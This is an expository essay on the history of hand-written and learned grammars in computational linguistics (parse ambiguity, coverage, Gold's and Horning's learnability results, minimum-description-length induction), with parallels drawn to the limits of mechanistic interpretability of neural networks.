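# Why symbolic grammars gave way to statistical methods, and what that implies for interpreting neural networks

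## What a grammar does, and what interpretability wants from a network

Computational linguistics is the study of how computers can analyse and produce human language. From the 1950s to the early 1990s, much of the field worked with grammars. A grammar is a finite set of explicit rules that specifies which strings of words are sentences and what structure each sentence has. Experts wrote most of these grammars by hand, while fewer researchers tried to make computers learn them from text. In the 1990s, methods based on counts from large collections of text displaced both approaches, and neural networks later displaced most of those methods. *Methods and Techniques of Processing*, by Chanod, Hobbs and colleagues, states that research on hand-written grammars had "virtually ceased" in the United States after the success of the statistical parsers.

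Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that studies neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the rules it follows. Researchers in the field try to explain the network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and some hope to produce an explicit model that a person can read. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes the goal in the post *an ambitious vision for interpretability* as fully understanding how neural networks work, and concedes that this might not be possible.

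One field tried to capture language in explicit rules and largely gave up, and another now hopes to capture neural networks in explicit models. How much of the first field's experience applies to the second depends on exactly what went wrong with grammars, and explaining that requires defining some terms.

### A grammar in six rules

In a context-free grammar, the most familiar kind, each rule rewrites one category as a sequence of categories or words, regardless of what stands around it. Six rules are enough for a small piece of English:

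```
S  → NP VP     a sentence is a noun phrase plus a verb phrase
NP → Det N     a noun phrase is a determiner plus a noun
NP → NP PP     ... or a noun phrase plus a prepositional phrase
VP → V NP      a verb phrase is a verb plus a noun phrase
VP → VP PP     ... or a verb phrase plus a prepositional phrase
PP → P NP      a prepositional phrase is a preposition plus a noun phrase
```

A word list completes the grammar: "the" is a determiner, "guard", "visitor" and "camera" are nouns, "watched" is a verb and "with" is a preposition. Anyone who starts from S and applies rules until only words remain has produced a sentence of the grammar. A parser works in reverse, taking a string of words and looking for ways the rules could have produced it. Each way is a parse, or structural analysis, of the sentence.

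"The guard watched the visitor with the camera" has two parses under these rules:

```
[the guard] [[watched [the visitor]] [with the camera]]
[the guard] [watched [[the visitor] [with the camera]]]
```

The upper parse uses VP → VP PP to attach "with the camera" to the watching, so the guard has the camera. The lower one uses NP → NP PP to attach it to "the visitor", so the visitor has it. The six rules don't determine which parse is intended, though a human reader would decide from context, often without noticing the choice. The number of parses also climbs steeply as sentences get longer. Adding "from the roof" to this sentence raises the count from two to five.

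Even a grammar this small shows why the approach is appealing. Two of its rules can apply to their own output, so half a dozen lines describe infinitely many sentences, and a person can check every line.

### Written, induced and probabilistic grammars

Where a grammar's rules come from and whether those rules have numbers attached are separate questions. People often conflate them when they tell the history as a contest between rules and statistics.

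In grammar engineering, an expert chooses every rule, tests the grammar on sentences, and repairs it. In grammar induction, an algorithm takes text, usually without any annotation of its structure, and produces a grammar that would account for it. The result can be purely symbolic, like the list above, with no numbers. A probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG, adds a probability to each rule, and the probabilities of all the rules that rewrite the same category sum to 1. Its rules may come from an expert or an algorithm.

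The toy grammar becomes a PCFG if we give its rules probabilities, say 0.8 for NP → Det N, 0.2 for NP → NP PP, 0.7 for VP → V NP and 0.3 for VP → VP PP. The probability of a parse is the product of the probabilities of the rules it uses, counting repeated uses. Both parses of the example use the same words, three instances of NP → Det N, and one instance each of S → NP VP, VP → V NP and PP → P NP. The only difference is a factor of 0.3 for the parse in which the guard has the camera and 0.2 for the other, so the first gets 60% of the probability and the second 40%. These probabilities make it possible to choose between parses, but the choice can be poor. In "the guard watched the visitor with the beard", the parse that gives the guard the beard would also get 60%, because the probability of the word "beard" enters both products equally.

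A PCFG is symbolic because its rules name categories that a linguist can read, and it is also statistical when someone estimates its probabilities from data. Sparck Jones, Gazdar and Needham (2000), in *Introduction*, describe a spectrum between the two approaches. A symbolic account with some statistical help, such as a parser that takes its preferences among rules from a collection of text, is near one end. Near the other end, numerical facts about text replace rules. Chanod and colleagues describe two machine translation projects that started from opposite ends in the early 1990s and moved toward each other. IBM's CANDIDE began with purely statistical training, and Pangloss began with hand-made rules. Three years and four rounds of evaluation later, CANDIDE's builders had added linguistic analysis to improve its quality, and Pangloss's builders were extracting knowledge automatically because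 they could not type it in fast enough.

The same chapter compares hand-written grammars with learned ones. Writing a grammar for a commercial translation system took about two person-years and produced some 500 to 800 rules, which covered roughly 80% of arbitrary sentences. Automatic systems trained for a few months under human guidance produced between 2,000 and 25,000 rules and covered over 90%. The learned systems also depended on people, who first had to annotate the training sentences according to some theory of syntax. The comparison is striking but hard to interpret, because the chapter doesn't define what counts as covering a sentence.

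### Coverage, brittleness and the long tail

Coverage is the share of cases in a stated collection that a description handles. For grammars, it has two meanings. Any-parse coverage is the share of sentences for which the grammar yields at least one parse. Correct-parse coverage is the share for which its parses include the right one, the structure a competent reader would assign in that context. Correct-parse coverage cannot exceed any-parse coverage and can be far lower.

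Suppose we delete NP → NP PP from the toy grammar and try the remaining five rules on a hundred sentences of the same shape as the example. All hundred still get a parse, because VP → VP PP is always available. If the prepositional phrase describes the visitor in forty of them, the grammar can no longer produce the correct parse for those forty. Any-parse coverage is 100%, but correct-parse coverage is 60%. In an extreme case, a grammar could have only two rules: a sentence may be a single word, or a word followed by a sentence. That grammar parses every string of words from the dictionary but gets the structure of almost none of them right.

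Even correct-parse coverage is a modest standard, because it requires only that the right parse be among the candidates. A program that needs one answer still has to pick it out. Adding rules tends to raise coverage in both senses but also to produce more wrong parses, which makes the choice harder.

Brittleness is sharp failure when the input differs slightly from what a system was built or tested on. If "closely" replaces "with the camera" at the end of the sentence, the toy grammar goes from two parses to none, because it has no rule for adverbs. It doesn't return a partial or less confident analysis. Adding probabilities alone doesn't help, because a rule missing from a PCFG has probability zero, and so does every parse that needs it. Chanod and colleagues report the common view that statistical systems hold up better on unexpected input, "where rule-based systems simply break down".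 A coverage figure can hide the problem entirely if the test sentences resemble those the grammar's author had in mind.

The long tail consists of the many rare cases that are each negligible but together make up much of the data. It makes progress slow for anyone who writes rules one at a time. Suppose a grammar lacks a thousand constructions, each of which occurs, independently of the others, in one sentence out of two thousand. Each missing construction affects only 0.05% of sentences, but together they affect about 39%, and a grammarian would have to add some 560 of them to halve that loss. Vocabulary also has a long tail. Among the lessons that researchers on written text had learned from speech recognition, Sparck Jones and colleagues list that no lexicon is ever comprehensive and that a system must handle words it has never encountered. Learning from data does not remove the problem,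 since a rare construction supplies few examples to learn from.

### A causal model small enough to read

A sparse symbolic causal model of a network is a graph of variables and causal links that should reproduce what the network computes. It is sparse because it has few variables and links, and symbolic because each variable stands for something a person can name. It is causal if changing one variable has the effect in the network that the graph predicts.

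Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an example with two central variables in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. One test task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, they found a "quote detector" neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark and a "quote type classifier" neuron that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the detector to locate the opening mark and copies the classifier's value from there to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The whole circuit, meaning the part of the network that carries out this task, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The model still did the tasks when the researchers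 froze everything outside such circuits at its average value, but performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit.

The theory of causal abstraction supplies a stricter test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks the reduction of a large model to a small one into three operations: marginalization, variable merge and value merge. For the quotation marks, this means leaving out most neurons, treating units that act together as one variable, and reading a range of activation values as "double". To test the small model, a researcher runs the network on one input, records the activation that corresponds to one of the small model's variables, and writes it into a run on another input. If the value for a single mark is written into a run that began with a double mark, the small model predicts a single mark at the end. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the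 small model's faithfulness is measured by the share of these swaps that have the same effect in it as in the network, and that the abstraction is exact at 100%. The definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) requires a match for every input and every intervention, which no experiment on a large network can check exhaustively.

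In ordinary networks, where nearly all weights are nonzero, researchers need further tools even to find readable variables. These tools include sparse autoencoders and the attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). Some researchers pursued the same aim in the 1990s by extracting finite-state automata, which are equivalent to a very simple kind of grammar, from recurrent neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, connects today's circuits with that work.

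For such a model, coverage is the share of the network's behaviour that it accounts for, which again can mean matching the outputs or matching how they are produced. A small model may reproduce the right outputs by a different route from the network's, much as a grammar may supply a wrong parse. Barez and colleagues add that a circuit which suffices on the test examples can miss edge cases and redundant pathways. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write short descriptions of when a single weight matters. Like the two-rule grammar that accepts everything, the description "always" would account for the weight's whole effect and explain nothing, so they rejected any description that applied to more than half of the positions in the text.

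An explanation would be brittle if it stopped holding when the inputs changed. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues found that some of the circuit's nodes, though not all, keep exactly the same meaning across the full range of training text. A network can also be brittle even when the explanation of it holds. In another of their circuits, the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this explanation that a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did.

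The long tail would consist of rare mechanisms, each too minor to appear in a small graph. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li et al., 2021), which calls its own explanations a "sparse, symbolic causal graph", shows how such a tail can go unnoticed. It writes a network's output on one input as a sum of contributions from combinations of input words. For example, "take", "it" and "easy" together push the output towards "calm down". An input of *n* words has 2ⁿ possible combinations. Keeping all of them reproduces the output exactly on every version of the input with some words masked, and keeping the 10 to 100 largest was usually enough for a good approximation. But different inputs produce different graphs, so a small graph for each input does not limit how many patterns the network uses over all inputs. These graphs also link inputs to outputs without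 describing the steps in between, so they are faithful in a weaker sense than a model whose predictions still hold after swaps inside the network.

Interpretability researchers can expect the grammarians' trouble again because networks learn from the same untidy material. A commenter on *an ambitious vision for interpretability* objects that reality is very detailed, that AI systems inherit much of this detail, and that a human cannot contain all of it. To the extent that a language model handles the rare constructions that defeated written grammars, a complete account of the model would have to include them too, along with whatever it has learned about the world. Interpretability does have some advantages over grammar writing. A grammar had to do the parsing itself, so its failure left a program with no analysis, whereas a network keeps running when someone's explanation of it fails. Researchers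 can also change one variable inside a network to test an explanation, which grammarians could not do with English. It is hard to judge in advance whether these advantages are large enough. Barez and colleagues call the reduction of a network to a readable causal model "inherently lossy", and point out that the size of the loss is difficult to estimate, because an estimate would require understanding the computations that the small model was meant to explain.

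## Hand-written grammars of English up to 1990

Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957) gave later grammar writers their aim. Chomsky wrote that a grammar should generate all the strings of words that are sentences of a language and none that are not. He did not have computers in mind. As Sampson explains in *Probabilistic Parsing* (1992), he expected the grammars of different languages to share unforeseen formal properties, which would be evidence that much of grammar is innate. His work also discredited an older method, distributional analysis, which looked for structure in the patterns in which words occur. According to Marcus (1994), in *New Trends in Natural Language Processing*, Chomsky had shown only that this method was not enough by itself, but most linguists thought he meant they should abandon it.

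Computer scientists came to the same aim through their work on compilers. A compiler translates a program written in a language such as C into machine code, and to do so it works out the program's structure from a set of rules that define well-formed C. Software can turn such a set of rules into a parser automatically. When linguists and computer scientists began to work together closely, around 1980, both groups assumed that they would build parsers for English in the same way, by writing the grammar and then deriving the parser from it. Sampson, a critic of this plan, grants that nobody thought it would be easy, but he objects that English, unlike C, has no committee to decide what counts as valid. A C compiler may reject a program over one misplaced comma because the committee's rules settle the matter, whereas an English parser that rejects ordinary English is a bad parser.

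### How a feature grammar works

Plain categories like those in the toy grammar cannot enforce agreement between subject and verb. If we add "guards" and "watches" to its word list, the rule S → NP VP accepts "the guards watches the visitor". We could split the categories and write a separate copy of the rule for each combination of person and number, but that makes six copies, and tense, case and question forms multiply them further.

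Grammarians of the 1980s dealt with this by replacing each category with a bundle of features, such as number, person and case, each with a value. A value can also be a variable, which stands for any value until something fixes it. To apply a rule, the parser matches the bundles in the rule against those of the words and phrases it has found. This matching, called unification, fails if the same feature has two different values, and otherwise fills in the variables. *A Formalism and Environment for the Development of a Large Grammar* gives the example of "a boys". The rule for noun phrases uses one variable for the number of both the determiner and the noun. "A" sets it to singular, but "boys" requires plural, so the match fails. "The boys" passes because "the" has no number of its own.

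As part of the Alvey Programme, a British government research initiative in information technology, teams at Cambridge, Lancaster and Edinburgh wrote a grammar of English, a dictionary with a word analyser, and a parser. The grammar eventually had around 800 rules and a lexicon of about 64,000 entries for 40,000 words. By 1991 more than fifty institutions had a copy.

The manual for the project's software, Carroll, Briscoe and Grover (1991), in *A Development Environment for Large Natural Language Grammars*, shows what the grammarian typed. This is the rule for verb phrases such as "watched the visitor":

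```
VP/TAKES_NP : VP --> H[SUBCAT NP], N2.
```

The part before the colon is the rule's name. H is the head of the phrase, here the verb, and N2 is a full noun phrase. SUBCAT holds the verb's frame, the kinds of phrase that must follow it. The lexicon lists "watch" with the frame NP, so it can fill the H position, while "sleep" has a different frame and cannot.

The comma leaves the order of the two parts open. A separate rule, which applies throughout the grammar, puts any item with a SUBCAT feature before any item without one, so verbs and prepositions come before their objects. Other general rules copy features such as number from the head to the phrase that contains it. The grammarian therefore states each regularity once, and the software works out its effects on every rule. The expanded rules are much harder to read than the ones the grammarian wrote. In the expanded rule for ordinary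 clauses, the counterpart of S → NP VP, the sentence category alone has about a dozen features.

A further device, the metarule, makes new rules out of old ones. The metarule for the passive looks like this:

```
PASS : VP --> W, N2. ==> VP[PAS] --> W, ( P2[by] ).
```

A single line in the grammar makes the software add a passive rule for every verb-phrase rule that contains a noun phrase. The passive rule drops the noun phrase, keeps whatever else the original rule contains (W), and adds an optional phrase with "by". For example, from the rule for "watched the visitor", the software derives one for "watched by the guard", as in "the visitor was watched by the guard".

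A metarule can also apply too widely. In a sample session in the manual, the user tests a small grammar of 17 basic rules and finds that it accepts "a pound is cost by fido". The grammarian had written a separate rule for verbs like "cost", which take a noun phrase but have no passive. That rule also contained a noun phrase, so the metarule applied to it anyway. The user narrows the metarule, and the grammar then rejects the sentence. Next the user has the system generate every noun phrase of up to two words, which produces "pound a", an error the user leaves unfixed. Such interactions are easy to find among 17 rules. Marcus suggested that large grammars ran into a complexity barrier like the one in large software projects, because their parts interacted too much for a team to develop them separately and then join them. As evidence, he noted that almost every large grammar in existence had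 a single author, who had worked on it for a long time.

### Sentences with no parse

Developers usually tested their grammars on sentences they had chosen themselves. The Alvey software, for instance, kept a file of sentences meant to represent what the grammar covered, and the grammarian parsed them again after each change. Marcus writes that many systems were developed from fewer than several hundred examples. These systems worked tolerably when people typed requests to them, because users quickly learned which phrasings to avoid, but newspapers and manuals are written without regard to what a parser can handle.

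Briscoe estimated in 1994 that the Alvey grammar found at least one parse for only about 20% of sentences in general text. Carroll and Briscoe reported this figure in 1996 in *Apportioning Development Effort in a Probabilistic LR Parsing System Through Evaluation*, and in a footnote they call this kind of coverage a weak measure.

On unseen text, the largest source of error was the lexicon, which often lacked a frame for some word, usually a verb. If the lexicon lists "help" with a noun phrase ("helped the visitor") but not with a bare verb phrase ("helped carry the camera"), a sentence containing the second use gets no parse, however good the rules are. Carroll and Briscoe measured the effect with a newer grammar of about 400 rules, which worked on part-of-speech labels and let every verb take every frame. They took 250 sentences that this grammar could parse and restricted each verb to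 the frames in the Alvey lexicon. Thirty-one of the sentences, or 12%, lost all their parses. The Alvey lexicon lacked many uses of the words it listed, even though it was large for its time, with 40,000 words, and its compilers had drawn it semi-automatically from a learners' dictionary.

Hand-written grammars also lacked rules for some everyday English. Sampson tested the 1987 release of the Alvey system for a commercial client and found that it had no parse for "Can you suggest an alternative?" or "Which college is the oldest?". He could not get it to accept "King John VIII" in any spelling. He accuses theorists of passing over everyday matters such as names, postal addresses, sums of money, headlines and punctuation. They had a reason to leave these out, since the grammar of British addresses is unlikely to reveal anything about the human mind, but a practical parser needs rules for them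 as much as it needs rules for questions.

Making a grammar more permissive lets it parse more sentences. The newer grammar, which ignored verb frames, found at least one parse for 79% of the sentences in Susanne, a collection of varied American prose. But a Susanne sentence of average length, about 20 words, would be expected to have about 240 parses, and more than a tenth of the sentences had over 100,000.

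### Sentences with too many

Developers had known about this second problem for years. In 1982 Church and Patil, in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, counted the parses of commands like "Put the block in the box on the table". Either the block is already in the box and should go on the table, or the box is on the table and the block should go into it. Adding "in the kitchen" gives five parses, and a fourth prepositional phrase gives fourteen. These are the Catalan numbers, a well-known series in combinatorics:

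Cat(n) = C(2n, n) − C(2n, n−1)

In this formula, n is the number of prepositional phrases, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The formula gives the number of ways to arrange n correctly matched pairs of brackets, each of which corresponds to one way of grouping the phrases. The first term counts all sequences of n opening and n closing brackets, and the second subtracts those in which a bracket closes before it has opened.

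| Prepositional phrases | Calculation | Parses of the "put" command | Parses with "watched" in the toy grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 − 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 − 15 | 5 | 14 |
| 4 | 70 − 56 | 14 | 42 |
| 5 | 252 − 210 | 42 | 132 |

The toy grammar is one step ahead in the series because it lets "watched" take any number of phrases, while "put" takes exactly one, for the destination. Each added phrase multiplies the number of parses by a factor that approaches four as sentences grow. Church and Patil tested the formula by giving a parser called EQSP sentences of the form "It was the number of products of products of products". With nine prepositional phrases, the parser found 4,862 parses, as the formula predicts.

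Other ambiguities add to the number of parses or multiply it. If a word can be a noun or a verb, the total is the sum of the parses for each reading. If a subject and a predicate are each ambiguous, the total is the product of their counts. Church and Patil used these regularities to store all the parses compactly, so that a program could delay choosing among them until it had more information. This saved computing time but did not supply the knowledge needed to choose.

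In *Statistical Methods and Linguistics* (1996), Abney argued that the surplus parses would survive even in a perfectly sound grammar. The string "the a are of I" looks like nonsense, but an are is a unit of area, a hundredth of a hectare, and letters can serve as nouns. If a surveyor's map labels large segments with capitals and one-are plots with small letters, the string is a natural description of a plot. Similarly, "the cows are grazing in the meadow" has a second parse as a noun phrase about a kind of are. "John saw Mary" can refer to a Mary associated with John saws, on the pattern of "Typhoid Mary" and "Gatling gun".

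Removing the noun "are" from the lexicon would make the grammar reject "a hectare is a hundred ares", which is ordinary English, and the noun "saw" is too common to remove on grounds of rarity. Abney also took a sentence more or less at random from a book by the philosopher W. V. Quine and built a parse in which "might" is a noun, as in "might and right", "end up" is an adjective, as in "we turned the box end up", and "abstract" is a substance, as in "three pages of abstract". Each reading has a respectable precedent, but Abney judged the whole parse both grammatical and completely absurd.

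Forbidding the odd constructions doesn't solve the problem either. Abney compares it to squeezing a balloon, because every preference that the grammarian turns into a rule removes some absurd parses but also the correct parse of some other sentence. For example, standard grammars require an adjective to come before a noun that modifies the same head, as in "old stone wall". Exceptions are hard to think of, but Abney lists several, including "highland igneous formations".

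Abney's examples are contrived and do not measure how often the problem arises, but the parse counts from Church and Patil's parser and from the Susanne sentences show that it arises constantly. Abney explains why stricter rules cannot solve it. People find one reading natural and do not notice the rest, and a grammar that only separates possible readings from impossible ones cannot represent that difference. He concluded that grammars need weights in addition to their rules.

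### Four parsers and 35 sentences

In the summer of 1990, Black, Lafferty and Roukos at IBM tested how well the leading parsers worked. *Development and Evaluation of a Broad-Coverage Probabilistic Grammar of English-Language Computer Manuals* reports that they drew 35 sentences of 13 words or fewer at random from several million words of Associated Press news. Four of the major broad-coverage parsers for general English analysed the sentences. Each researcher then scored all 140 parses separately, and their tallies were identical or very close.

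The marking was lenient. A parse had to delimit and label the obvious units correctly, such as noun phrases, prepositional phrases and clauses, and get the parts of speech roughly right. The best parser was correct on 60% of the sentences, and the other three were each below 40%. In early 1992 the creator of another well-known system ran a similar test, scored it himself, and reported 30% correct.

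Black and colleagues do not name the parsers, and at least one of the parties had insisted that no results become public. They remark that this reluctance to publicize results was common and understandable. It also helps explain how researchers could have the impression, which Black and colleagues set out to check, that good parsers of English were readily available.

The sample was small. The best parser succeeded on 21 of 35 sentences, or 60%, so by the usual statistical estimate its true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 74%. The testers were also about to propose a rival method, a grammar combined with a statistical model, and had a reason to find fault with existing parsers. Even so, the conditions favoured the parsers. Sentences in general prose average around 20 words and have many more possible parses, so scores on them would almost certainly have been worse. Three of the field's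 best systems failed on most of the short news sentences under lenient marking, and that shortfall is too large to blame on the sample.

The scores do not show why the parsers failed because, as Marcus points out, they combine two nearly opposite problems. In some cases the grammar produced a great many parses and the system chose the wrong one, and in others the grammar did not produce the correct parse at all. To separate these problems in future, Black and colleagues proposed reporting correct-parse coverage and holding the average number of parses steady while the grammarian works, so that nobody could raise coverage just by making the grammar allow more parses.

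### Does the list of constructions end?

Geoffrey Sampson argued in 1987 that linguists could not complete a grammar by patiently adding missing constructions, because the number missing was not limited. He had parsed by hand about 40,000 words of published British English from the LOB Corpus, and he examined the most frequent category, the noun phrase. He sorted the noun phrases into types by the sequence of their immediate parts, using a coarse set of 47 labels. For example, a determiner followed by a singular noun is one type, and a determiner, an adjective and a singular noun make another.

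The 8,328 noun phrases fell into 747 types. The most common type, determiner plus singular noun, made up about 14% of the phrases. Over half of the types occurred only once, and together these made up more than 5% of the phrases.

The frequencies followed a regular curve. Let f be the frequency of a type as a fraction of the most common type's frequency, and let p be the share of all noun phrases that belong to types no more frequent than that. Sampson found that p was very close to f raised to the power 0.4. Because the exponent is small, p shrinks far more slowly than f, so rare types together make up a sizeable share of noun phrases. If the curve continues, one noun phrase in a thousand belongs to a type that occurs at most once in a billion words. Nobody could check that much text to decide which types a grammar should allow. Sampson compared writing the rules to walking towards the foot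 of a rainbow, and concluded that the work would never end.

Lolita Taylor, Claire Grover and Ted Briscoe replied in 1989, in *The Syntactic Regularity of English Noun Phrases*. According to Sampson, they argued that his list of types was long because he described phrases in a flat way. A few rules that combine freely produce many types. One rule for a determiner and a noun, plus one each for an adjective, a modifying noun, a prepositional phrase and a relative clause, yields sixteen types even if no modifier appears twice. They reanalysed his noun phrases with the Alvey grammar and found that its frequent rules generated most of the rare types. They reported that the grammar correctly analysed 97% of his noun phrases.

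Sampson disputed that figure. The researchers had checked the phrases by hand, because the automatic parser sometimes ran out of resources and sometimes returned too many parses for them to search for the right one. They had also removed the punctuation because they did not consider it part of syntax, although five of his 47 labels were for punctuation marks. He also found it hard to believe that a system which had failed on simple questions in its 1987 release had become so good by 1989.

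The 97% figure conflicts less than it seems to with the 20% estimate for general text, because they measure different things. The 97% is for noun phrases and depends on what the rules could generate in principle. The 20% reflects what the program did with its actual lexicon on whole sentences, which missing verb frames affect most. Even if the grammar handles 97% of noun phrases, the remaining 3% would affect many sentences. Sampson's text has a noun phrase about every five words, so a 20-word sentence has around four. If failures are independent, roughly one such sentence in nine would contain a noun phrase that the grammar could not analyse, and other parts of the sentence could also fail.

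Taylor, Grover and Briscoe were right about the number of rules. A short list of rules can produce an endless list of types, so a count of types is little guide to how large a grammar has to be. Sampson replied that he had said so himself in 1987, and that his question was how anyone could know which combinations to allow. Rules that combine freely also allow combinations that nobody has ever used, and each of these is a potential wrong parse. The parses that Taylor and her colleagues found too numerous to check were a result of this. Writers also keep breaking rules that look safe. English grammar supposedly bars "itself" as the subject of a clause, but Bertrand Russell wrote in a magazine that each side in a conflict assumes "that itself loves peace".

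Sampson's stronger claim, that the list never ends, rests on extrapolating a curve from 40,000 words to a billion, which he called "admittedly a big 'if'". He also did not think his doubts settled which kind of parser to use. In 1992 he rated the Core Language Engine, a system from the research institute SRI International that relied on a hand-written grammar, as the best overall, ahead of his own statistical parser.

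Carroll and Briscoe later reported on extending their 400-rule grammar, which took about one person-year in all. They worked from the Susanne sentences and used transcripts of British radio as an independent check. Between November 1993 and July 1994, any-parse coverage rose from 48% to 75% on Susanne and from 34% to 67% on the transcripts. The gain on the transcripts means that the new rules captured English in general and not just the Susanne sentences. Over the next five months, coverage rose by less than four points on Susanne and less than two on the transcripts, while the number of parses per sentence increased. They then worked on ensuring that the correct parse was among those found, and coverage did not change. Many of the remaining failures on Susanne were fragments of dialogue, which the parser rejected because it accepted only complete sentences. The researchers chose not to relax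 that requirement because doing so would have increased ambiguity.

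## Attempts to learn a grammar from raw text

If a computer could work out a grammar from a collection of sentences, grammarians would not have to search for missing rules. In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky called a method for doing this a discovery procedure, and he doubted that anyone could devise one. *On the goals of linguistic theory* (Portelance and Jasbi, 2024) compares it with two less ambitious procedures that Chomsky also defined. A decision procedure takes a body of text and one proposed grammar and determines whether that grammar is the best one for the text. An evaluation procedure picks the best of several proposed grammars. Only a discovery procedure doesn't need a grammarian to propose a grammar first. Two mathematical results from the late 1960s seem to contradict each other on whether a discovery procedure can exist.

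### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) models learning as repeated guessing. A language is a set of strings. The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from the language, in any order and possibly with repeats, that includes every sentence at least once. It never receives strings labeled as outside the language. After each sentence, it guesses a language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes, though it doesn't have to know that it has reached that point. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class and every permitted sequence.

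Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives the condition that makes a class unlearnable. The class contains an endless chain of languages, each of which has all the sentences of the one before plus some more, and it also contains the language that pools the whole chain. For example, let L₁ consist of "good" and "very good", let L₂ add "very very good", and so on, and let L∞ allow any number of "very"s. The proof constructs a sequence that defeats any given learner:

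1. Present the two sentences of L₁ over and over until the learner settles on L₁.
2. Then present the three sentences of L₂ over and over until it settles on L₂. Everything presented so far also belongs to L₂, so the rules of the game allow this.
3. Continue in the same way with L₃, L₄ and the rest.
4. If the learner never settles on the right language at some stage, that stage goes on forever, and the learner has failed on that language.
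5. If it settles at every stage, it changes its guess infinitely often. But the sequence now contains every sentence of L∞ and nothing else, so the learner has failed on L∞.

A learner that always guesses the smallest language fails at step 5, and one that jumps to L∞ fails at step 4 because no sentence from a smaller language will rule out that guess.

The languages of finite-state grammars, which are simpler than context-free grammars, already include such a chain. *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (Horning, 1969) stresses how much depends on the form of the evidence. Gold's learners can identify even context-sensitive languages, a larger class than the context-free ones, if they also receive strings marked as wrong. Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which classes of languages are learnable from correct sentences alone, and *Language generation in the limit* describes these classes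 as very limited.

Johnson points out that the theorem's proof doesn't depend on the internal structure of the languages. People have often misread the theorem as a statement about how complicated human languages are. Any single language is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses it, and an infinite class of languages is learnable if no two of them share a sentence. Giving the learner more memory or a clever strategy doesn't help, because the proof covers every possible learner. The only ways to avoid the result are to restrict the class of languages or to change the learning setup.

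### Sentences drawn at random

Gold allowed the sentences to arrive in the worst possible order, with the longer ones held back until the learner has committed itself. Horning assumed instead that the sentences are independent random draws from a probabilistic grammar, so each one should appear about as often as its probability implies. The absence of a sentence is then evidence against a grammar that makes it likely. If a probabilistic grammar for L∞ gives "very very good" a probability of 1/8, the chance of seeing a hundred sentences without it is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or less than two in a million. A learner that sees a hundred sentences without it therefore has good reason to drop that grammar.

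Horning's procedure starts with an infinite list of grammars, each with a prior probability, its probability before any sentences arrive. It multiplies each grammar's prior by the probability that the grammar gives to the sentences so far. By Bayes' theorem, this product is proportional to the grammar's probability given the sentences, so the procedure picks the grammar with the highest product. It has to check only finitely many grammars at a time, because far enough down the list the prior alone is smaller than the best product already found.

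Horning proved that this works with high probability. For any factor N and any small probability ε, once the sample is large enough, the chance is greater than 1 − ε that the correct grammar is at least N times as probable as every grammar that assigns different probabilities to sentences. Gold required success on every sequence, whereas Horning allowed failure on extremely unlikely sequences.

Neither Gold's theorem nor Horning's predicts what a program will learn from a million words of English. Gold's theorem shows that every learner fails on some language when the sentences arrive in a certain order, but the class of human languages may not contain the chain of languages his proof requires, and ordinary text is not ordered to make a learner fail. Horning's theorem guarantees eventual success, but as Pereira (2000) observes in *Formal grammar and information theory*, it does not relate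 sample size to how well the grammar will do on new sentences.

The theorem also doesn't account for computing time. With 15 categories and 48 parts of speech, there are 4,095 possible rules that rewrite a category as two categories or as one part of speech. These rules form 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ possible sets, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Horning also restricted himself to unambiguous grammars, while a broad grammar of English may give a single sentence thousands of parses. He considered independent sampling a strong assumption, and sentences in connected text clearly violate it.

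### The shortest description

To use Horning's method, a researcher has to decide how probable each grammar is in advance. Ray Solomonoff had proposed a way to do this in 1964: write the grammar in binary code, and halve its prior probability for every additional bit. In 1995 Chen, in *Bayesian Grammar Induction for Language Modeling*, built a program on this idea. Maximizing the product of the prior and the probability of the text is the same as minimizing

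l(G) − log₂ p(O | G)

where l(G) is the length of the grammar G in bits and p(O | G) is the probability it gives to the observed text O. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the text with the grammar's help. Without the first term, the winner would be a grammar that lists the training sentences and generates nothing else.

A small example shows how the score decides whether two categories should become one. Suppose the text consists of sentences such as "guard watched camera" and "visitor watched guard", in which people watch people or things but things never watch anything. One grammar has separate categories for people (A) and things (B), and the other merges them into N:

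```
Separate (16 symbols)      Merged (12 symbols)
S → A watched A            S → N watched N
S → A watched B
A → guard                  N → guard
A → visitor                N → visitor
B → camera                 N → camera
B → ladder                 N → ladder
```

If each symbol takes 5 bits, the separate grammar takes 80 bits and the merged one 60. If all options are equally common, encoding a sentence with the separate grammar takes 3 bits, one each for the choice of S rule, the subject and the object. The merged grammar needs 4 bits, two each for the subject and the object, because each is one of four nouns. Merging therefore shortens the grammar by 20 bits but adds one bit to each encoded sentence.

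| Sentences in the text | Separate categories | Merged category |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 + 30 = 110 bits | 60 + 40 = 100 bits |
| 20 | 80 + 60 = 140 bits | 60 + 80 = 140 bits |
| 40 | 80 + 120 = 200 bits | 60 + 160 = 220 bits |

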